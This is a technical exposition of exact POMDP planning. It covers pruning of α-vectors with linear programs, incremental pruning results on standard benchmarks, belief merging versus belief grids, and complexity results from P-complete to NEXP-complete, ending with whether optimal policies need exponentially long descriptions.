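The quickest test for whether a plan can be deleted compares its vector with another plan's, state by state. In the tiger problem, the plan "listen, then open the door on the side reported" is worth −84.5 wherever the tiger is. Listening twice is worth −2 wherever the tiger is, so the planner can delete the first plan.

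This test misses plans that lose only to several others taken together. For example, three plans for the last three steps might each have the agent listen twice and then, depending on the two reports, either open the left-hand door or listen again.

| The agent opens the left-hand door if | Value, tiger on left | Value, tiger on right |
|---|---|---|
| both reports were "right" | −5.23 | 4.95 |
| at least one report was "right" | −30.47 | 7.75 |
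| the second report was "right" | −17.85 | 6.35 |

Neither of the first two plans beats the third in both states, but the third is never the only best plan. It ignores the first report, which is as informative as the second. All three plans are worth 3.93 when the tiger is on the left with probability 0.1. Above that probability, the first plan beats the third, and below it, the second plan does.

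To detect such cases, the planner solves a linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Given a candidate vector w and a set U of other vectors, it looks for the belief b that makes d as large as possible while

Σₛ b(s) [w(s) − u(s)] ≥ d for every u in U.

If the largest d is positive, w has a higher value than every vector in U at the belief found, which is called a witness for w. Otherwise, the planner can delete w. A full pruning pass solves about one such linear program per candidate, with one variable for each state and one for d.

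In the undiscounted tiger problem, pruning after every step reduces the numbers to these:

| Steps left | All policy trees | Candidates built from survivors | Vectors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 27 | 27 | 5 |
| 3 | 2,187 | 75 | 7 |
| 4 | 14,348,907 | 147 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 × 10¹⁴ | 75 | 9 |

The set of plans can shrink as well as grow. With four steps left, an agent that is sure enough should open a door immediately, and this one plan replaces several that listen first.

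Pruning also shortens the written plan. Every subtree of a surviving tree can be a survivor from a shorter horizon, so the planner can store each subtree once and point to it. Kaelbling and colleagues drew their finite-horizon plans this way, merging nodes that stood for the same tree. The five sets above have 29 members in total, so an optimal plan for every belief and every horizon up to five fits in a graph of 29 nodes, while a single five-step tree written out in full has 31 nodes.

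### What pruning achieved on standard problems

Cassandra, Littman and Zhang (2013), in *Incremental Pruning*, first presented in 1997, tested exact planners on nine small problems from the literature. On some, they ran value iteration until it converged; on the rest, they stopped at the longest horizon that an older algorithm could reach in two hours. The last column below uses A × Nᴼ, where N is the number of vectors kept, to calculate how many candidates one more update would create without pruning.

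| Problem | States | Actions | Observations | Steps | Vectors kept | Candidates for one more step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1D maze | 4 | 2 | 2 | 70 | 4 | 32 |
| Part painting | 4 | 4 | 2 | 371 | 9 | 324 |
| 4x4 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 374 | 20 | 1,600 |
| Network | 7 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 438 | 767,376 |
| 4x3 CO | 11 | 4 | 11 | 367 | 4 | 1.7 × 10⁷ |
| Cheese | 11 | 4 | 7 | 373 | 14 | 4.2 × 10⁸ |
| Aircraft ID | 12 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 258 | 6.9 × 10¹² |
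| Shuttle | 8 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 481 | 7.7 × 10¹³ |
| 4x3 | 11 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 436 | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ |

A planner that generated every candidate before pruning finished only the first three problems within eight hours. It failed on 4x3 CO, which needs just four vectors, because with eleven observations those four can combine in millions of ways.

Incremental pruning, which Zhang and Liu had proposed in 1996, avoids this waste. For each action, the planner combines the vectors for the first two observations and prunes the result, then adds the vectors for the third and prunes again, and so on. This is safe because a partial sum that is never best cannot become best when the planner adds the same vectors to it and to the other sums. Cassandra and colleagues also showed that the pruned set never shrinks as the planner adds observations, so no intermediate pruned set is larger than the final one for that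 action. The fastest version solved all nine problems in under an hour and a half each.

Incremental pruning reduces the work of finding which vectors to keep, but not the number that must be kept. The fastest version took 146 seconds to solve the Shuttle problem for seven steps and 2,768 seconds for nine, about 19 times as long.

### Why pruning comes with no guarantee

In the worst case, the planner can't delete anything, and it is easy to construct an example where this happens. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* mentions this possibility, as do Kaelbling and colleagues, who add that it seems to be rare in practice.

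Suppose a prize will become available at one of the next k steps, and the agent wins 1 point if it presses the correct one of two buttons at that step. The hidden state is the correct button and the number of steps until the prize, which makes 2k states, plus one for after the prize has gone. The agent learns nothing from its observations, so a plan is a sequence of k button presses, and there are 2ᵏ possible plans.

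Each of these sequences is the unique best plan at some belief. If the agent believes that the prize is equally likely to come at each step, and that the correct button at each step is the one in a given sequence, then following that sequence is certain to win the point, and any other sequence would miss it with some probability. With k = 20 there are 41 states and 1,048,576 α-vectors, none of which can be deleted.

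Yet an agent that knows its starting belief in this problem needs only a list of 20 button presses. The million vectors specify what to do from every possible belief. The set of α-vectors can therefore be far larger than the description of a good plan from one starting belief. Whether a plan from one starting belief can also need an exponentially long description is a separate question.

Feng and Zilberstein (2012), in *Region-Based Incremental Pruning for POMDPs*, measured how many combinations survive pruning when the vectors are random. They generated sets of ten vectors over ten states, one set for each imagined observation, then pruned the sums formed by taking one vector from each set. With two sets, 67 of the 100 combinations survived. With four sets, 1,740 of 10,000 survived, and with ten sets, roughly 700,000 of 10 billion survived. The surviving fraction fell from 67% to 0.007%,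 but the number of survivors grew by a factor of roughly two or more with each extra set.

These experiments increase the number of observations in a single update, so they don't measure growth with the horizon. Feng and Zilberstein also warned that random vectors may not resemble those in typical problems, although they noted that it is easy to construct a POMDP that produces any given set of vectors in one step.

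Researchers have continued to speed up pruning. *Accelerated Vector Pruning for Optimal POMDP Solvers* (Walraven and Spaan) splits up the linear programs so that the planner doesn't have to handle all the constraints at once. *Improved Vector Pruning in Exact Algorithms for Solving POMDPs* (Hansen and Bowman, 2020) builds on such methods. Hansen and Bowman explain that the standard linear programs grow with both the number of surviving vectors and the number of states, which severely limits the size of problem that exact planners can handle. Faster pruning helps when there are many useful vectors, but the planner still has to store and combine them all.

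### When histories merge into the same belief

A planner that knows the starting belief can ignore every belief the agent cannot reach.

In the tiger problem, many histories produce the same belief, because only the lead matters. After t reports since the last opening, there are 2ᵗ possible sequences but at most 2t + 1 beliefs. After exactly 20 reports, the 1,048,576 sequences produce only 21 beliefs, because the lead must then be even. Of these sequences, 184,756 produce a belief of 50%.

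This merging depends on two features of the problem. The tiger stays put while the agent listens, so the order of the reports doesn't matter. The two reports are also equally reliable, so they cancel exactly.

Suppose the tiger switches doors with probability 0.2 each time the agent listens, just before the report. The order of the reports then matters, because an older report is weaker evidence about where the tiger is now. If the agent starts with a 50% belief that the tiger is on the left, hearing "left" then "right" lowers it to 30%, while hearing "right" then "left" raises it to 70%.

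No two sequences of the same length lead to the same belief. Before each report, the possible switch brings the probability of "left" to somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. After a report of "left" it must be at least 0.58, and after a report of "right" at most 0.42, so two sequences with different last reports give different beliefs. If the last reports are the same, the beliefs can only be equal if they were already equal one step earlier, since the update for a given report never maps two different beliefs to the same one. Repeating this argument for each earlier step shows that two sequences leading to the same belief must be identical. Twenty reports can now produce 1,048,576 different beliefs.

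All of these beliefs still lie between 0 and 1, though, and most are extremely close together. A planner that tolerates errors of up to half a percentage point could round them to 101 values. The number of beliefs stays exponential after rounding only if exponentially many of them are far apart, which requires many states.

Golowich and colleagues gave an example of this with a fairly good sensor. There are m states, all equally likely at the start, and the horizon is also m. After each action, the sensor reveals the state with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a blank reading. For every pair of states i and j, the agent has an action that moves the world to j if it is in i and changes nothing otherwise.

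A blank reading is equally likely in every state, so it doesn't change the probabilities. As long as the readings are blank, the agent can therefore move probability between states as it likes, in units of 1/m. With four states, the belief starts as (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). Moving state 1 to state 2 makes it (0, 1/2, 1/4, 1/4), and then moving state 3 to state 4 makes it (0, 1/2, 0, 1/2). The agent can reach every belief whose entries are multiples of 1/m this way. With 20 states, there are about 69 billion such beliefs.

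Many of these beliefs are also far apart. The usual measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two beliefs assign to any one event, which ranges from 0 to 1. Golowich and colleagues showed that a planner must store a number of beliefs exponential in m to have one within 1/2 of every reachable belief.

The agent is unlikely to stay uncertain for long. The probability of getting t blank readings in a row is 2⁻ᵗ, and because the moves are deterministic, a single revealing observation tells the agent the state from then on. After ten steps, the agent is still uncertain in only about one run in a thousand. A planner that tries to cover every reachable belief fails on this example, but one that covers the likely beliefs can do much better.

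### A table of histories or a grid of beliefs

Golowich and colleagues compare two simple planning methods that come with guarantees, and both take exponential time. The first works backwards through a table of all histories and finds an exactly optimal policy in time about (O × A)ᴴ. The second works backwards through a grid of beliefs and finds an ε-optimal policy in time about (poly(H)/ε)ˢ, where S is the number of states and poly(H) is a polynomial in the horizon H.

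The grid method stores a value for each of a finite set of beliefs. When an update produces a belief between grid points, the method uses the value at the nearest one. The resulting errors add up over the horizon H, so the grid must become finer as H grows, but only polynomially.

For the tiger problem over 50 steps, the table would need entries for up to 6⁵⁰ histories, or about 8 × 10³⁸. A belief here is a single number, and rewards range from −100 to 10. Even with the worst possible rounding errors, both in the stored values and in the choices the agent makes from them, 2.3 million evenly spaced beliefs are enough to guarantee a policy within 1 point of the best. Storing one value for each belief at each step takes about 115 million numbers. Merging histories that lead to the same belief takes far fewer, because the agent can reach only 101 beliefs in 50 steps and the planner can store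 those exactly.

Laser tag over three steps, by contrast, has at most 150³, or about 3.4 million, histories, far fewer than the number of points in even a coarse grid of beliefs. A grid over the 870 states in which every probability is a multiple of 1/10 has about 7 × 10²² points. The grid also approximates beliefs poorly. If the robot thinks every state is equally likely, the nearest grid point puts all the probability on ten states, at a total variation distance of 0.99 out of a possible 1.

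So the table avoids the curse of dimensionality but is subject to the curse of history, and the reverse is true of the grid. The table's advantage in laser tag disappears quickly as the horizon grows. By step 11, the upper bound on the number of histories already exceeds the number of points in that coarse grid.

A planner can combine the two ideas by following histories forward from the starting belief and merging those that lead to nearly the same belief. This works well for the tiger problem, but in the example with blank readings, the planner would still have to store exponentially many beliefs to cover them all. Point-based planners therefore select a limited set of beliefs to plan for. The failure of these methods doesn't prove that every method must take exponential time, but results in complexity theory make it unlikely that any planner can avoid it on all problems.

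## How hard is it to compute an optimal policy?

Exact planners, tables of histories and grids of beliefs can all take exponential time, and there is strong evidence that no fast method exists. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987) that planning with hidden state is PSPACE-complete. A fast method for it would therefore give a fast method for every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

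### The question and the complexity classes

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the time or memory needed to answer them grows with the length of the input. For POMDPs, the usual question is whether a given POMDP with horizon H has a policy whose expected total reward is at least a given number B. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002) note in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* that finding an optimal solution is at least as hard as answering a threshold question like this. A planner that can answer it can also find the best value by binary search on B, as Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001) do in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. The value has a polynomial number of digits, so a polynomial number of questions is enough.

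The input consists of the tables of transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards, plus the horizon written in unary, so a horizon of 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols rather than four digits. If the horizon were written in digits, a short input could describe an exponentially long run. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) uses the unary convention too.

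P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input length n, such as n³. NP is the class of questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. One example is satisfiability, the question of whether the variables in a logical formula can take values that make it true. A computer can quickly check any proposed values, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds values that make the formula true when they exist. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP is like P but allows exponential time. NEXP is like NP, except that the proof may be exponentially long and checking it may take exponential time.

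PSPACE contains NP because a computer can try the possible proofs one at a time and reuse the same memory for each. EXP contains PSPACE because a memory of p bits has only 2ᵖ configurations. A program that runs for more than 2ᵖ steps has returned to an earlier configuration and will loop forever.

A problem is hard for one of these larger classes if a computer can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time without changing the answer. It is complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. A polynomial-time method for one PSPACE-complete problem would therefore give polynomial-time methods for every problem in PSPACE, including every problem in NP.

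Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXP, but not that it differs from NP or PSPACE. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (28 November 2026) still described P versus NP as unsolved. PSPACE-completeness is therefore strong evidence against a polynomial-time planner, but not a proof that none exists. It is stronger evidence than NP-completeness, because P must differ from PSPACE if it differs from NP, and could differ from PSPACE even if it equals NP.

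Some results rest on a stronger assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, which implies that satisfiability takes exponential time even when each clause has only three variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) disproved this hypothesis with a faster algorithm found by an internal Claude model, and OpenAI announced a similar result the same week. The discovery has no practical effect on planners. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. Neither algorithm runs in polynomial time, and the hardness results for POMDPs described below don't depend on the hypothesis.

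Quasipolynomial growth is faster than polynomial growth but slower than exponential growth. A typical example is n raised to the power log₂ n. For n = 1,000, this is about 8 × 10²⁹, compared with 10⁹ for n³ and about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. Some planners for POMDPs with informative sensors run in quasipolynomial time.

### Why polynomial memory is enough

A planner can run the recursion over histories without storing the exponentially large table if it explores the tree of histories depth first. It follows one history to the last step, goes back one step, tries the next observation, and combines the results as it goes. Once it has computed the value of a history, it can discard everything it computed about that history's continuations.

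The planner only has to store the branch it is working on, which has at most H levels. Each level holds the current action and observation, the running totals, and, for each state, the probability of reaching that state and making the observations so far. The planner does not divide these probabilities to turn them into beliefs, so their length grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

The planner must choose a single action for all the hidden states that fit a given history, because the agent cannot tell which of them it is in. A planner that chose the best action separately for each state would overestimate the value.

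For the tiger problem over 20 steps, this search stores 20 short levels of notes but goes through 3.7 × 10¹⁵ histories. At a billion histories per second, it would take about six weeks. Instead of storing a policy, the agent could rerun the search from its current history before each action. It would act optimally with polynomial memory, but each decision could take exponential time.

### Turning a logical formula into a POMDP

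To prove that planning is PSPACE-hard, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis started from the problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true, which was already known to be PSPACE-complete. Each variable in such a formula is either true or false and is introduced by "for all" or "there is". A list of clauses follows, all of which must hold. Each clause joins a few variables or negated variables with "or", so it holds if at least one of them is true.

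The formula describes a game in which two players set the variables in order. One player sets the "there is" variables and tries to make every clause true, while the other sets the "for all" variables and tries to make some clause false. The formula is true exactly when the "there is" player has a winning strategy.

In the POMDP, the agent takes the role of the first player, and coin flips replace the second. A run has four parts:

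1. One clause comes up at random, each with the same probability. The agent does not see which.
2. The variables come up in order. The agent chooses the value of each "there is" variable, and a fair coin decides the value of each "for all" variable. The agent sees every value.
3. If a value makes the hidden clause hold, the hidden state changes to record this.
4. At the end, the agent pays a cost of 1 if the hidden clause does not hold.

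If the formula is true, the agent can follow the winning strategy, which satisfies every clause whatever the coins show, so the expected cost is 0. If the formula is false, then for every policy, some sequence of coin flips makes at least one clause fail. With u "for all" variables and m clauses, that sequence has probability 2⁻ᵘ, and the hidden clause is one that fails with probability at least 1/m. The expected cost is therefore at least 1/(m2ᵘ). If we count costs as negative rewards, the formula is true exactly when some policy has expected value at least B = 0.

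The POMDP stays small because its state tracks only one clause, recording which clause was selected, whether it is satisfied yet, how far the run has progressed and the value just set. With n variables and m clauses, that gives 6mn + 2m + 1 states. The state does not include the earlier variables' values, so an agent that needs them has to remember them.

The clause has to be hidden, because an agent that could see it would only have to satisfy that one clause, which is usually easy. Since the agent can't see it, its choices have to satisfy every clause at once.

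Each variable takes two steps, one to set its value and one to show the value and update the record for the hidden clause. The random draw at the start and the payoff at the end add one step each, so n variables take 2n + 2 steps in total. The 1987 article printed 2m + 2, which an *Erratum* corrected to 2n + 2.

### A formula with two variables

The formula "for all x there is y such that (x or y) and (not x or not y)" is true, because y can always be the opposite of x. The first clause fails only if both variables are false, and the second fails only if both are true.

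The corresponding POMDP has 29 states and 6 steps. A coin sets x, the agent sees the result, and then the agent sets y. It has four possible rules for doing so:

| Rule for y | Expected cost if x is true | Expected cost if x is false | Overall expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite of x | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always true | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Always false | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Same as x | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

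The costs of 1/2 arise because one of the two clauses fails, and it has an even chance of being the hidden one.

When the agent has to set y, its latest observation shows only that y comes next, so it must remember the value of x to reach a cost of 0. An agent that has forgotten x can't get the cost below 1/4. If the agent could see the hidden clause, it wouldn't need to remember x, because it could set y to true for the first clause and to false for the second.

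The order of the variables also matters. The formula "there is a y such that, for all x, the same two clauses hold" is false. In its POMDP, the agent has to set y before the coin sets x, and the lowest possible expected cost is 1/4.

The agent's belief preserves the value of x indirectly. If x is true, the belief is split evenly between "first clause, holds" and "second clause, doesn't hold yet". If x is false, it is split between "first clause, doesn't hold yet" and "second clause, holds".

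A longer formula of the same type has 20 "for all" variables followed by 20 "there is" variables, each of which must take the opposite value of its "for all" partner. This gives a POMDP with 9,681 states and 82 steps. Before the agent sets its first variable, it has seen one of 1,048,576 sequences of coin flips. Each sequence requires different choices, so the agent must remember all 20 flips to always avoid the cost. Its policy can still be described in one sentence and found without search, but other formulas have no such obvious pattern. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also drew a corollary about the description length of policies computed and stored in advance, not the time needed to find them.

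The proof relies only on the difference between certain success and anything less, so it applies beyond expected rewards. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) restates the hard question as whether an agent can avoid every costly action with probability 1, over at most as many steps as there are states. It also extends the hardness result to agents that use a risk measure instead of an average, as long as the measure ranks certain success strictly above any gamble.

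### Approximation is hard too

In the POMDP built from a formula, the optimal expected cost can be almost the same whether the formula is true or false. With 50 "for all" variables and 100 clauses, a false formula guarantees only that the expected cost is at least about 9 × 10⁻¹⁸. A planner that accepts an error of one in a million could ignore a difference that small. So the 1987 proof leaves open whether a fast planner could always approximate the optimal value.

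Lusena and colleagues proved that, for POMDPs with no negative rewards, computing the best value to within any constant factor, even a thousand, is PSPACE-hard. No polynomial-time algorithm can do this unless P = PSPACE.

The proof begins with games that have a wide gap between the agent's best chance of winning when the answer to a question is "yes" and when it is "no". A 1992 result by Adi Shamir implies that a computer can translate any question in PSPACE into such a game, played against coin flips. If the answer is "yes", the agent has a strategy that wins with probability above 1 − 2⁻ᶜ, and if it is "no", every strategy wins with probability below 2⁻ᶜ. The constant c can be as large as desired.

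The POMDP has to detect a win without storing the values of all the variables. At the start of each round, it randomly chooses one variable and a value for it, which the agent does not see. The agent and the coins then set the variables in order. Half the time, the chosen variable gets the other value, and the round ends with no reward. Otherwise, the agent goes through the formula clause by clause and reports the value of each variable. If the reports make the formula true, the agent earns a reward of 2.

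The agent might cheat by reporting values that differ from the ones set earlier. If it does this for the chosen variable, it gets no reward in that round or any later one. The agent doesn't know which variable was chosen, so every false report is risky. Lusena and colleagues showed that over k rounds with n variables, cheating can add at most 2n to the total reward. The value is therefore above k(1 − 2⁻ᶜ) if the answer is "yes" and below k2⁻ᶜ + 2n if it is "no". With 10 variables, c = 10 and 1,000 rounds, the value is at least 999 for "yes" and at most 21 for "no".

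Lusena and colleagues also considered planners whose error is at most a fixed amount, such as 5 points. Planning remains hard even with this allowance, because multiplying every reward by a huge number makes an error of 5 points negligible. But the hardness doesn't depend on huge rewards. Dividing the rewards in the example by 2,000 keeps the total between 0 and 1. The value is then about 0.5 or more for "yes" and about 0.01 or less for "no", so a planner that could compute it to within 0.2 could still tell "yes" from "no".

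When no reward is negative, a planner can quickly tell whether the highest expected reward the agent can achieve is above zero. It only has to look for one possible path from the starting state to a rewarded action. If the agent performs the actions along that path in order, it has some chance of getting the reward, even if it ignores its observations. But the planner may be unable to tell quickly whether the highest expected reward is 21 or 999.

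These results all concern the worst case. Lusena and colleagues stress that existing methods are fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs. But unless P = PSPACE, no polynomial-time planner can guarantee a good approximation on every POMDP.

### What makes planning easier or harder

The complexity of deciding whether some policy is worth at least B can change with the assumptions about the agent's sensors, the dynamics or the horizon, as the table shows. The horizon is finite except where marked infinite.

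| Problem | Complexity | What a policy has to specify |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the state | P-complete | An action for each state and step |
| No observations | NP-complete | A list of H actions |
| Deterministic transitions and observations, unknown starting state | NP-complete | At most one list of H actions per starting state |
| Each observation reveals the state or is blank | NP-complete | An action for each last revealed state, time of revelation and current time |
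| Every state has some chance of being revealed, and the other observations can differ | PSPACE-complete | Up to one action per observation sequence |
| General POMDP | PSPACE-complete | Up to one action per observation sequence |
| General POMDP, infinite discounted horizon | Undecidable | Up to one action per observation sequence of any length |
| Two or more agents with separate observations | NEXP-complete | A separate policy for each agent |

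Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that planning for an agent that sees the state is P-complete, which suggests that using many processors in parallel would not make it much faster.

In the NP-complete cases, an optimal policy fits in a table of polynomial size. Finding the right table is hard, but a computer can calculate a given table's expected reward in polynomial time and so confirm that the answer is "yes".

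When the agent receives no observations, finding the best list of actions is NP-hard. The proof takes the POMDP built from a formula, makes every variable a "there is" variable and removes the observations. The agent can then avoid all penalties exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Lusena and colleagues showed that approximation is also hard in this case. They chained together m² copies of a similar problem, where m is the number of clauses, and gave a reward only to an agent that succeeds in every copy. If the formula can't be satisfied, the agent gets through each copy with probability at most 1 − 1/m. With 10 clauses and 100 copies, its chance of a reward is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%, whereas a list of actions that satisfies the formula is certain to earn it.

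In a problem with deterministic dynamics, only the starting state is uncertain. Under a deterministic policy, each starting state leads to one sequence of observations. With 20 possible starting states, the agent can encounter at most 20 different sequences, however long the horizon is. Its policy tree therefore has at most 20 branches, and the planner can ignore all other histories. Bovy and colleagues credit earlier work by Littman and by Bonet for placing this problem in NP. It is also NP-hard because it includes problems with no observations.

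A deterministic sensor is not enough to make planning this easy. Lusena and colleagues point out that a modeller can turn any POMDP with random observations into one with deterministic observations by moving the randomness into the transitions, which requires only polynomially more states. In the PSPACE-hard construction, coin flips continue throughout the run, so the number of observation sequences can double with each flip.

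In October 2026, Bovy and colleagues proved that planning is NP-complete if each observation either reveals the state or is blank. This includes the example by Golowich and colleagues for which a grid of beliefs fails. In that example, the agent can reach exponentially many beliefs, but any single policy visits only a small fraction of them.

Each revealing observation resets the belief to certainty. After that, the agent sees only blanks until the next revelation, so a deterministic policy produces a fixed sequence of actions and beliefs. The agent's next action therefore needs to depend only on the last state revealed, when it was revealed, and the current time. For 20 states and 20 steps, a table of these actions has at most 4,220 entries. The exponentially many beliefs come from the different policies the agent could follow, and the hard part of planning is choosing among those policies.

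A blank can still carry some information. Suppose two states are equally likely, and the sensor reveals one of them with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. After a blank, the second state is 90% likely. The problem remains in NP because there is only one kind of blank, so histories do not branch further between revelations.

The result changes if the sensor can give several different readings when it doesn't reveal the state. Bovy and colleagues proved that planning is then PSPACE-hard, even if the sensor reveals the true state half the time. They added these revelations to the POMDP built from a quantified formula. With probability 2⁻ᴴ, the agent never gets a revelation and has to play the original game. Costs are never negative, so the agent can achieve an expected cost of exactly 0 only if it also has a winning strategy for that case.

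The NP-hardness proof for sensors with blanks uses the same idea. Long runs without revelation are rare, so these proofs show only that exact planning is hard. An approximate planner can do badly in such runs and still be close to optimal, which is one reason informative sensors allow quasipolynomial algorithms.

An agent may know that one of several POMDPs is correct, but not which one, and look for the policy with the best worst-case value. According to *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives*, this problem is still PSPACE-complete, and so is its approximate version. The best policy may have to randomise, but it never needs to mix more deterministic policies than there are models.

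Uncertainty about the model can make the easier cases harder. Bovy and colleagues considered an agent that sees a distinct label for every state but doesn't know which of several labellings is in use. Each model is an MDP, so planning for any one of them takes polynomial time, but finding the policy with the best worst-case performance across all of them is PSPACE-complete. But problems with no observations, or with deterministic dynamics, remain NP-complete when there are several models.

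### Infinite horizons

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999, 2003) proved that no algorithm can answer the threshold question for every POMDP with an infinite discounted horizon. They built on an older result about probabilistic automata, which are machines that read a string of symbols and move at random between states. No algorithm can always decide whether some string makes such a machine accept with probability above a given threshold. Choosing the string one symbol at a time amounts to planning without observations.

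Undecidability doesn't prevent a planner from approximating a discounted value, because distant rewards count for very little. In the tiger problem with a discount factor of 0.95, all the rewards after step 149 together change the value by less than 1 point. By looking further ahead, a planner can make the range of possible values as narrow as needed. It can eventually determine whether the best value is above or below the threshold B, unless the two are exactly equal, in which case it may keep narrowing the range forever without reaching an answer.

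That method fails without discounting, because a reward in the distant future can count as much as one today. Lusena and colleagues cite Madani and colleagues for an infinite-horizon case in which no algorithm can even approximate the best policy.

### Several agents with separate observations

Planning becomes harder still when two or more agents share a goal but each sees only its own observations. Bernstein and colleagues proved that this problem is NEXP-complete, even if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. P is known to differ from NEXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists, even if P equals NP. If EXP also differs from NEXP, as most researchers believe, the problem takes more than exponential time in the worst case.

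The depth-first search that works for one agent fails with two. The first agent must choose the same action whenever it has made the same observations, whatever the second agent has seen. The cases that require the same choice therefore lie on different branches of the search tree, and a planner that discards one branch before starting the next could choose inconsistent actions.

Bernstein and colleagues proved hardness using a tiling problem, where the task is to cover a huge square grid with tiles so that neighbouring tiles match. The input contains only the matching rules and the side length in binary, so 21 binary digits can specify a grid with over a trillion squares. In the corresponding planning problem, each agent learns the location of one random square, digit by digit, and must name a tile for it. The agents then repeat their locations, and they lose reward if they misreport a digit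 that the process has secretly stored or if their tiles break the rules.

Neither agent knows the other's square, so they can be sure of avoiding a loss only if both choose their tiles from the same valid tiling of the whole grid. Their policies then specify a tile for every square. The problem remains NEXP-complete even if the two agents' observations together always determine the state.

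## Does an optimal policy need an exponentially long description?

The answer depends on how the policy is written. A planner can write the same policy as a table of histories, a policy tree, a list of α-vectors, a finite-state controller or a computer program. A finite-state controller is a policy that runs on a fixed number of memory states, such as the five values of the counter for the tiger problem. For some POMDPs, the program takes a few lines, while the other four forms are all exponentially long.

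### Repeating 20 random bits

Suppose an agent sees 20 random bits, one per step, and must then repeat them in order. This recall task is a simpler version of the formula with 20 coin flips in the previous section.

A model with about 1,600 states and a horizon of 40 steps can give the agent the same task, whereas a model whose hidden state stored all 20 bits would need more than a million states. At the start, a random draw picks one of the 20 positions, and the agent does not see which. The hidden state records that position, its bit, the bit now on display and the time. The agent loses 1 point if it gets the chosen bit wrong and nothing for other mistakes. Any bit could be the chosen one, so the agent must repeat all 20 correctly to be sure of losing nothing.

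| Description | What it contains | Size for the recall task |
|---|---|---|
| Table of histories | An action for every possible sequence of actions and observations | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ entries |
| Policy tree | An action for every possible sequence of observations | 22 million nodes |
| α-vectors | A vector for each plan that is best at some belief | At least 1,048,576 with 20 steps left |
| Finite-state controller | An action and the next memory states for each memory state | 1,048,576 memory states |
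| Program | Instructions for computing the action | A few lines |

The controller needs this many memory states because the agent learns nothing more after the last bit. If two different sequences left it in the same memory state, it would give the same 20 answers to both, and those answers would be wrong for at least one of them. So each of the 2²⁰ sequences needs its own memory state.

That number is also enough. Each memory state can be a string of 20 bits, where each new bit enters on the right and pushes out the leftmost one. To answer, the agent names the leftmost bit, shifts the string left by one, and repeats. This rule is the short program in the last row of the table, and it needs only 20 bits of storage to run. For a task with 1,000 bits, a controller would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ memory states, but the program would be the same except for the number of bits it specifies.

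There are just as many α-vectors. Once the agent has seen all the bits, it knows the bit at each position and considers every position equally likely to be chosen. The only plan with no expected loss at that belief is to repeat exactly those bits. So each of the 1,048,576 possible answers is the only best one at some belief the agent can reach from the start. By contrast, in the earlier example with two buttons and a prize, an agent that knew its starting belief needed only one plan out of a million.

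These lower bounds don't rest on any unproved assumption. But a program can store any table, tree, list or controller and look up the action in it, so it never has to be much longer than those descriptions. It is harder to determine whether every POMDP has an optimal policy with a short program.

### Why the program has to be fast

An optimal policy has a short description if we don't limit the time it takes to choose an action. "Solve this POMDP exactly and take the action you find" is one such description. The depth-first search described earlier carries out this instruction with the same program for every POMDP, so the description is only a fixed number of lines longer than the model. But choosing each action may take exponential time.

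The question is therefore meaningful only if the agent must compute its action quickly. A succinct description of a policy is a short string from which a polynomial-time program can compute the policy's action for any history. The string can differ between POMDPs and take any amount of time to prepare, but the program must be the same for all of them.

This definition covers most of the ways an agent might store a policy. Controllers with polynomially many memory states, lists of polynomially many α-vectors, and the weights of moderately sized neural networks are all succinct descriptions. Letting the agent keep notes makes no difference if it can update them quickly, because the program can reconstruct them by replaying the history. The belief is one such set of notes, so if a policy has no succinct description, the difficulty must lie in choosing an action from the belief.

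*On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies* (Liberatore, 2004) emphasised that the difficulty of finding an optimal policy does not determine how long the policy must be. For example, the halting problem asks whether a given program ever stops. The answer is a single bit, even though no algorithm can always find it. So the PSPACE-completeness of planning doesn't by itself imply that optimal policies are long.

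### Corollary 1 of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that an efficient way to act optimally is unlikely to exist "even if an arbitrary amount of precomputation is allowed". Their Corollary 1 states that unless PSPACE = Σ₂ᵖ, no polynomial-time program can act optimally on every POMDP, even if it is given a polynomial-length string for each one that took arbitrarily long to prepare.

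Σ₂ᵖ is the class of questions of the form "is there a string x such that, for every string y, a certain check succeeds?", where both strings have polynomial length and the check takes polynomial time. NP has the same form without the "for every" part. Adding more alternations between "there is" and "for every" produces the higher levels of the polynomial hierarchy. PSPACE contains the whole hierarchy because it includes the problem of evaluating quantified formulas, in which the number of alternations can grow with the formula's length. If PSPACE equalled Σ₂ᵖ, an algorithm could rewrite any such formula in polynomial time as one with a single "there is" part followed by a single "for every" part. Most researchers think the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

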